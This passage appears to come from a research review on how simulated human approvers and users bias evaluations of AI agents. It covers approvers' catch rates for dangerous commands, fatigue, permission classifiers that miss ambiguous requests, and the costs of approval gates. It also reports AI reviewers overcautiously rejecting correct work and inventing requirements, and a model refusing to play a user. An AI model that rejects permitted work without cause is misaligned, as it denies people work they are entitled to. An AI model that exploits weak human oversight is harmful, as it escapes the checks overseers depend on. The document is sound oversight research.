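Suppose the simulated approver has roughly the catch rates that Anthropic's testers had, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and that the dangerous actions are spread evenly over 125 requests. Its average catch rate is:

(50 × 0.17 + 75 × 0.05) / 125 = 9.8%

About 90% of the dangerous actions get through. The same calculation for other approvers, each seeing all 125 requests, gives very different results:

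| Simulated approver | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% |
| 17% catch rate for 50 requests, then 5% | 90% |
| Fixed catch rate of 13.6%, the average for Anthropic's testers | 86% |
| Turan's formula with a capacity of 25 | 52% |
| Fixed catch rate of 66%, about the average for players of the game | 34% |
| Oracle | 0% |

The number of requests the approver sees also matters much less with the testers' rates. Suppose a perfect guard sent only the 83 dangerous actions to the approver and let the rest run. Under Turan's formula, the share of danger getting through would fall from 52% to 37%. With the testers' rates, it would fall only from 90% to 88%, because the approver catches so little even when fresh.

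Turan's reviewer still catches 20% when exhausted, more than the testers caught when fresh. But the testers' rates may be too low for Turan's list, where two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, compared with one command per session in Anthropic's test. Somebody who had just refused several requests would probably read the next one carefully. The players in Wauters' game, who knew to expect threats and saw them often, caught two-thirds of them. That suggests rarity and warning matter a lot, although the game also had different commands and a time limit.

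The difference in commands probably has the opposite effect. Anthropic's were clearly dangerous, while many of Turan's were borderline or disguised. People who miss an obvious threat would presumably do no better with an encoded one.

For ordinary coding, where danger is rare, the testers' rates are a better starting point than Turan's curve. For a test that is mostly attacks, neither is well supported. The sudden drop at request 50 is also a simplification, because Anthropic doesn't report the catch rate in between, and the decline may be gradual.

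Turan argues that the simulated figures for how much danger gets through are lower bounds, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. That would follow if people also tired at least as fast as the formula assumes, but nobody has shown that they do. The game can't test this because each play ends after about ten commands.

### Asking a language model to play the approver

Instead of using formulas, a researcher could have a language model judge each request in the role of a particular kind of person. This could produce more realistic mistakes, because the model would respond to the content of the request. Turan had three such personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, each label all 125 actions. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more judges) of 0.52. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly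 well with each other (0.71 on Cohen's kappa), while the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47).

The instructions clearly changed how lenient the model was. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan considered only 42 safe, so the pragmatic persona must have labelled at least 45 of the 83 dangerous actions safe. But the model made these mistakes about actions it had examined, which is different from a person clicking "approve" without reading. None of the personas tired either, because the fatigue in Turan's simulation comes entirely from the formula.

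Language models that review other models' work tend to err in the opposite direction from the people in Anthropic's test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence included a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its checks, from nothing to a detailed account of every step.

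The models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, however long the account was. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, with the rate rising from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The most affected model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96% with the longest account, which also included a claim that a specific requirement had been double-checked. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

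Part of the problem was that the display in these conditions didn't show which restaurant the customer reviews described. This was the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms. When the reviews were labeled, Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate for the longest account fell to 65%, but false alarms still rose with the length of the account in three of the five models. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found explanations can make people trust a machine too much. They didn't test people on their own tasks, so they don't claim a direct comparison.

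### Why a lenient model is still too observant

Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues use, separates how well a reviewer can tell good from bad (d′) from how readily it rejects (c, the criterion):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The reviewer leans towards rejecting when c is negative and towards accepting when c is positive.

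With no account to read, the five models together had a d′ of 2.4 and a c of −0.9. Combining the testers' 13.6% catch rate with a 3% false-alarm rate gives a d′ of 0.8 and a c of 1.5. This comparison is rough because the 3% comes from ordinary users and the tasks differ, but the testers would lean towards accepting even if their false-alarm rate were 50%.

If a persona made the models much more lenient but no less observant, so that they rejected only 3% of correct work with d′ still at 2.4, they would catch about 70% of the faults, five times the testers' rate. A simulated approver who rubber-stamps work therefore needs a lower d′ as well as a more lenient criterion, which in practice means sometimes not looking at the work.

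### The same pattern in hardware code

The models in Chen and colleagues' study could always see the evidence of a fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave models a harder job, because they had to judge code that describes digital circuits and could not run it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. Each pair has one correct and one faulty module written to the same specification, and simulation confirmed which was faulty. Most of the faults were real mistakes that language models made when writing such code. Each reviewer saw one module at a time.

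Eleven of the 12 models missed no more than 3.5% of the faulty modules. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Across all 12, there were 325 false rejections and 59 misses. Some models misapplied rules of the programming language, and others invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

This isn't true of all language models. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of correct modules and missed only 3.5% of faulty ones, so it was a good reviewer. Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3% of faulty modules but also rejected 41.2% of correct ones, which makes it a poor imitation of somebody who accepts nearly everything.

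Running a model several times doesn't produce much human-like variety either. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models for every module, with some randomness in the output, and all five of a model's answers matched in 93% to 94% of cases. A simulated team of five approvers made this way would mostly make the same mistakes.

The reviewing interface can also change the pattern of errors. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small models reviewed a proposed choice among seven policies. They had to name a recommendation, which could be the one already proposed. Each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali then added an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. On 48 tasks, Qwen3-8B now kept every correct proposal, but it also kept 19 of 48 that broke a binding rule. Mistral-Small-24B still replaced all 48 correct proposals.

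With the new choices, Qwen3-8B missed 40% of violations and raised no false alarms, which is much closer to how people approve commands. But an extra option on a form caused this change and had the opposite effect on the other model, so a researcher can't assume that a realistic approval prompt will produce a realistic approver.

A reviewer tuned to avoid interrupting people can also miss requests it should block more often than it blocks requests it should allow. Anthropic's permission classifier did this in its published figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than the published one.

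### Deciding whether to read before judging

Splitting approval into two steps can lower d′. A random draw first determines whether the simulated person reads the request. If not, the program approves it; otherwise, a language model judges it.

If the model catches 89% of the dangerous commands it judges, as Anthropic's classifier did in the experiment with testers, the simulated person would have to read about 19% of requests early in the session (0.17 / 0.89) and about 6% after 50 prompts (0.05 / 0.89) to match the testers. The simulation can then lower this rate gradually, without instructing a language model to act tired.

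The choice of model still matters. If a model refuses 39% of the harmless requests it reads, a simulated approver that reads only 19% of them would refuse 7.5% overall, more than double the 3% that Claude Code users could be refusing. The approver should also be more likely to read requests that look alarming, since most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey reported looking more closely at risky ones. The probability of reading could depend on a score like DeCCaF's.

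### Fitting the approver to people

With enough recorded decisions, a researcher could estimate these probabilities instead of inventing them:

1. Record many people's decisions on requests, including planted ones whose correct answer is known.
2. For each decision, note the kind of request, how many requests the person had already handled and who the person was.
3. Fit one statistical model to the harmful requests, predicting whether the person approved them, and another to the harmless ones, predicting whether the person refused them.
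4. Check both models on people whose decisions were not used to fit them.
5. In the simulation, calculate the probability for each request and draw a random number to decide.

For the harmful requests, the model might be:

chance of approval = σ(a + b × how routine the request looks + c × requests already handled + the person's own tendency)

DeCCaF shows that modelling individual people's errors doesn't require every person to judge every request. Alves and colleagues trained a single model of the whole team on one analyst's decision per case, with the analyst's identity as an input. Each analyst contributed about 2,900 decisions. The model could use what the analysts had in common and still learn how they differed. The analysts were simulated, however, so the model's accuracy with real ones is unknown.

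The two large sets of human decisions each lack something this model needs. Anthropic's has realistic prompts and long sessions, but only one planted command per person and no published false-alarm rate. The game's data has many threats per person and includes errors on harmless commands, but plays are short and threats are common.

Wauters found that players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more towards the end, much like the warm-up and fatigue curve in FALCON. But players may rush when they are running out of time, as Wauters notes, and a pattern over ten commands is weak evidence of how people would do on the hundredth. The number of commands each player completed can't be used to separate fatigue from differences between players, because a mistake froze the game for a few seconds and left less time for further commands.

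To measure how a person's attention declines, a study would need to plant at least two dangerous commands per person, one early and one late. People who notice the first may start looking for others, though if they caught it at the testers' early rate, most would reach the second without suspecting anything. The study could also plant the early command for only half the participants and check whether the two halves respond differently to the late one.

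Planted commands may also be easier to spot than real ones. For 42 of the circuit designs, Mahmud compared real faults with artificial ones that changed a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 artificial ones. If people do the same, a catch rate measured with crude planted commands will be higher than the rate for real ones. A study could reduce this problem by using commands from incidents such as those Zhong and colleagues collected.

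Recovery during breaks is another gap. FALCON's experts recover overnight. Turan's reviewer never recovers, so 125 requests in an hour have the same effect on it as 125 over a week. In practice, requests arrive whenever an agent needs something, and one person may be supervising several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang model that situation, but without any effect on accuracy. To fit recovery, researchers would need the time of each request and decision, which a coding tool could record automatically. They would also need a way to tell whether a quick approval was careless, which they can't do from the logs unless some of the requests are known to be harmful.

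## Does the choice of stand-in change which system looks better?

A realistic stand-in is worth building if it could change a decision, such as whether to run an agent with or without a person. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found success rates up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with people, and only the human-gated version of a system gets that boost. Magentic-UI beat its autonomous version with both of its simulated users, by 12 points with one and 22 with the other, but in other comparisons the stand-in or the set-up around it can change which version does better.

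### A user who controls the phone

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company to τ-bench's shop and airline. In one kind of task, a customer reports that mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 played the customer, with 30 tools for reading and changing the settings of a simulated phone.

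The researchers also ran the agent without a customer. It controlled the phone itself and received a ticket describing the problem and what would count as solving it. With the customer, the agent solved 34% of the 114 phone tasks when running on GPT-4.1 and 42% when running on o4-mini. Without the customer, those rates rose by 18 and 25 points, to about 52% and 67%.

In HAS-Bench, adding a user raised success by 8.4 points on average. This doesn't conflict with the τ²-bench result, because the autonomous agents started with different information and tools. In HAS-Bench, the autonomous agent lacked information that only the user had. In τ²-bench, it received a full written description of the problem and could operate the customer's phone itself. A researcher can therefore make the same kind of user seem helpful or harmful by choosing what the autonomous agent receives.

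The comparison suits Barres and colleagues' aim of separating an agent's reasoning from its ability to guide somebody. It is little help in deciding whether a phone company should keep the customer involved, since the company can't switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone. The gap was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions and under 20 on the longest ones, where both versions usually failed.

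Mistakes by the simulated customer caused some of the lost points. Annotators read 50 of the phone conversations and found customer mistakes in eight, three of them serious enough to make the task impossible. At that rate, these mistakes would explain at most about 6 of the 18 or 25 points. In the airline tasks, 13 of 100 conversations contained a mistake of this kind, which is more than the average gain in HAS-Bench.

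A simulator can also refuse to play the user. When Phan and colleagues tested their trained agents with several commercial models as the user, Claude Opus refused in a persuasion task. The researchers warn that the resulting scores of zero don't measure the agents' ability. An autonomous version would never lose points this way because it doesn't need a simulated user.

The customer's personality also affected how well agents did. Barres and colleagues gave some customers the profile of a patient 41-year-old office administrator, others that of a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technology, and the rest no profile. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. With no profile, which is the easiest choice for a researcher, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

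### Simulated partners and real ones

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared autonomous and collaborative versions of the same agent, with simulated users and with people. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing tables of data. The agent and its partner share a workspace, and either can edit it or send a message at any time.

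GPT-4o played the simulated partner and had information that the agent lacked, such as a budget limit or the subheadings the paper needed. Each time something changed, GPT-4o chose whether to answer a question, give feedback, do some of the work, wait or finish. Each session had a limit of 30 steps.

The researchers then recruited 99 people who needed such work done or knew the field, and recorded 150 sessions with the collaborative agent running on GPT-4o. Each person then compared the result with what the autonomous agent had produced from their first request alone. The table shows the version of the collaborative agent that people used, which plans when to communicate. In the rows that count unfinished work as zero, the score is the share of tasks finished multiplied by the average quality.

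| GPT-4o agent | Trip planning | Related work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished alone | 87.3% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| Finished with simulated partner | 73.5% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Quality of finished work, alone (0 to 1) | 0.591 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| Quality of finished work, simulated partner | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.434 |
| Quality with unfinished work as zero, alone | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Quality with unfinished work as zero, simulated partner | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
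| Finished with a real person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People who preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |

With a simulated partner, which agent scores higher depends on how the researcher counts unfinished work. Shao and colleagues score quality only on finished tasks, and by that measure the collaborative agent does better on all three kinds of task. But an unfinished travel plan is no use to the person who needs it, and if unfinished work counts as zero, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher on two of the three.

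The same thing happens across the four base models in the simulated test. The collaborative agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons of finished work, but in only 5 of 12 when unfinished work counted as zero. Several of those differences are tiny, but a developer who looked at the second result would see little reason to add a person.

People preferred the joint result on all three tasks, and they finished every session. Shao and colleagues attribute this to people making sure the work got done. In the simulated sessions, the most common cause of failure was the agent ignoring its partner's messages. A person who notices this can insist or do the work themselves, and between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the workspace.

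The step limit may also explain part of the difference. The real sessions averaged 42 actions between the two partners, so a limit of 30 could have cut many of them short if it counted actions the same way.

The preference figures probably overstate the benefit of collaboration somewhat. The judges had helped to make one of the two results and knew which one. The autonomous agent also had only their opening request, so it could be marked down for missing wishes they mentioned later. A language model, which is a more neutral judge, also graded the related-work sections. It gave an average of 0.660 to those written with people and 0.658 to those written with the simulated partner. On that task, at least, the simulator seems to have given a fair idea of the quality of finished work, although the two sets of sections covered different topics.

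The simulated partner had also passed the usual tests of realism. Annotators judged its behaviour plausible in 90.3% of sampled sessions. When they compared a real session with a simulated one and felt able to tell which was simulated, they were right 56.9% of the time, close to chance. The agents also made similar kinds of errors with both partners. A simulated user can produce convincing transcripts and still give up on tasks that a person would have finished. Researchers validating a simulator could check whether it reproduces the difference between the two versions, as well as whether it sounds human.

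### How good does the reviewer have to be?

In many jobs, a person checks the finished result instead of helping along the way. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this checking an agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent has to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and states how confident it is.

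If the agent's confidence is below a threshold, a clinician reviews the case. Otherwise, the answer stands. The reliability of the whole system is:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if there was 95% confidence that it would reach the target. No clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers represented the reviewer with a single number, an assumed accuracy of 90%.

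GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone but needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (first half of cases) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Reliability with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Least accurate reviewer with whom it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |
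| Reliability with a reviewer who is right 60% of the time | 71.0% | 76.7% |

The last row applies the formula to the published figures. Sonnet 5 needs less review because its stated confidence better predicts when it is wrong, so a larger share of the cases it sends to the clinician need review. With reviewers who were right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would qualify and GPT-5.4 would not.

A reviewer who is right 60% of the time would also reverse the comparison between GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 with review. If the agents were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, GPT-5.4 had already correctly answered about 64% of the cases it sent for review, and Sonnet 5 about 46%. A reviewer who approved every answer would be right at those same rates, leaving the system no more reliable than the agent alone. Using the 60% reviewer as the stand-in would therefore make review appear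 to harm GPT-5.4 and help Sonnet 5.

It is hard to say whether 90% is realistic. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the reviewed cases may be harder than average, and that their difficulty may change with the threshold. A clinician who sees the agent's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. Because the procedure assumes 90%, no system could exceed that figure, however capable its agent.

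The amount of review at a single target is a noisy way to compare systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%. Qwen reports only a limited set of confidence values, and the nearest usable threshold took it well past the target. Overshooting the target doesn't explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 ended up further above the target with less review.

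### When does an approval gate pay?

For approvals, the comparison comes down to whether the harm that a gate prevents is worth more than the time and the lost work. A gate pays when:

p × d × H > n × w + f × L

- p is the chance that a task contains a harmful action, and H is what that action costs.
- d is the catch rate.
- n is the number of approvals per task, and w is the cost of each.
- f is the share of tasks lost because the approver wrongly refused something, and L is the loss each time.

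Suppose, only for illustration, that 1 task in 100 contains a harmful action that would cost $1,000. Each task needs 20 approvals at 5 cents each, which is about nine seconds of somebody's time at $20 an hour. The approver never wrongly refuses anything that matters, so f is zero. The expected harm without the gate is $10 per task and the approvals cost $1 per task, so the gate saves money if the approver catches more than 10% of harmful actions.

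| Approver | Catch rate | Harm prevented per task | Net gain per task | The gate pays if the chance of harm per task is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | $10.00 | $9.00 | 0.1% |
| Average for Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.36 | 0.74% |
| Testers late in a session | 5% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 2% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | $0 | −$1.00 | never |

In a study with a perfect approver, the gate would look worthwhile for any agent that causes harm in more than 1 task in 1,000. With approvers like the testers, it would lose money unless the agent caused harm in more than about 7 tasks in 1,000. Between those two rates, whether the gate looks worthwhile depends only on the choice of stand-in.

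The break-even catch rate is sensitive to wrongful refusals. If users refuse 3% of the 20 harmless requests in each task, they refuse an average of 0.6 requests per task. If one in ten of those refusals ruins the task, at a loss of $10, refusals add 60 cents to the cost per task. The break-even catch rate then rises to 16%, and the gate loses 24 cents per task with approvers who catch 13.6%.

Careless approvals are also cheaper, and the table doesn't include this saving. Clicking "approve" after one second costs about half a cent per request, or 11 cents per task. At that price, even a catch rate of 5% would leave a gain of 39 cents. Researchers should therefore take d and w from the same people, because combining an oracle's catch rate with the speed of somebody who isn't reading would make the gate look much better than any real one.

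The result also depends on what safeguards the autonomous version already has. If it runs with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, the person adds only the catches that the classifier misses. Anthropic's testers would have added only 0.6 percentage points to its classifier's catch rate. With the values above, that prevents about 6 cents of harm per task for $1 of attention. The gate would be worth its cost only if harmful actions were far more common or more expensive, as they might be for changes to a live database.

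Human approval also can't stop a mistake that never reaches the reviewer in a recognisable form. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and assess which safeguards could have reached the original mistake. Human review could have reached it in 31 runs, and an independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored could have reached it in 70. Human review was not the most direct remedy in any run.

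These are a model's judgements about transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with a reviewer in place. Most of the failures were wrong answers to questions, and hardly any run touched an outside system, so the proportion may differ for harmful actions. But if only a third of harmful actions were visible to the approver, the gain from a perfect approver would fall from $9 to about $2.30 per task, and the 36-cent gain at the testers' rate would become a loss of about 55 cents.

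### Which way each shortcut pushes the result

Most shortcuts in simulated studies favour the version that relies on a human, but some favour the autonomous one. Automatic approval can favour either, depending on how good a real approver would have been.

| Shortcut | Version it favours | Why, and when the direction could change |
|---|---|---|
| A user who always answers correctly | Human-gated | Real people make mistakes that the agent then builds on. The bias can reverse if the simulated user knows only a fixed text, because a person could go and check. |
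| A user who tells everything when asked anything | Human-gated | Vague questions earn complete answers. A user who never volunteers anything creates the opposite bias when the number of questions is limited. |
| An approver who is always right | Human-gated | The gate stops every harmful action, which no group of people in the studies so far has managed. |
| Automatic approval of every request | Unclear | It leaves out the harm that a person would stop, and also the time and the wrongful refusals. In the example above, it undervalues a gate with a 13.6% catch rate and overvalues one with 5%. If the study scores only completed tasks, it favours the human-gated version, because nobody refuses a harmless step. |
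| Questions that cost nothing | Human-gated | The benefit of each answer counts and the interruption doesn't. The size of the bias depends on what the user's time is worth. |
| Instant replies | Human-gated | Real answers may arrive after the agent has gone the wrong way. The bias is smaller if the agent has other work to do while it waits. |
| A short step limit with a simulated partner | Probably autonomous | Messages use up steps, and real people may push an unfinished task to the end. Only Collaborative Gym offers evidence of this, and it didn't test the limit separately. |
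| An autonomous version that starts with everything the user knows | Autonomous | The person has nothing left to contribute and can only slow the agent down, as in τ²-bench. |
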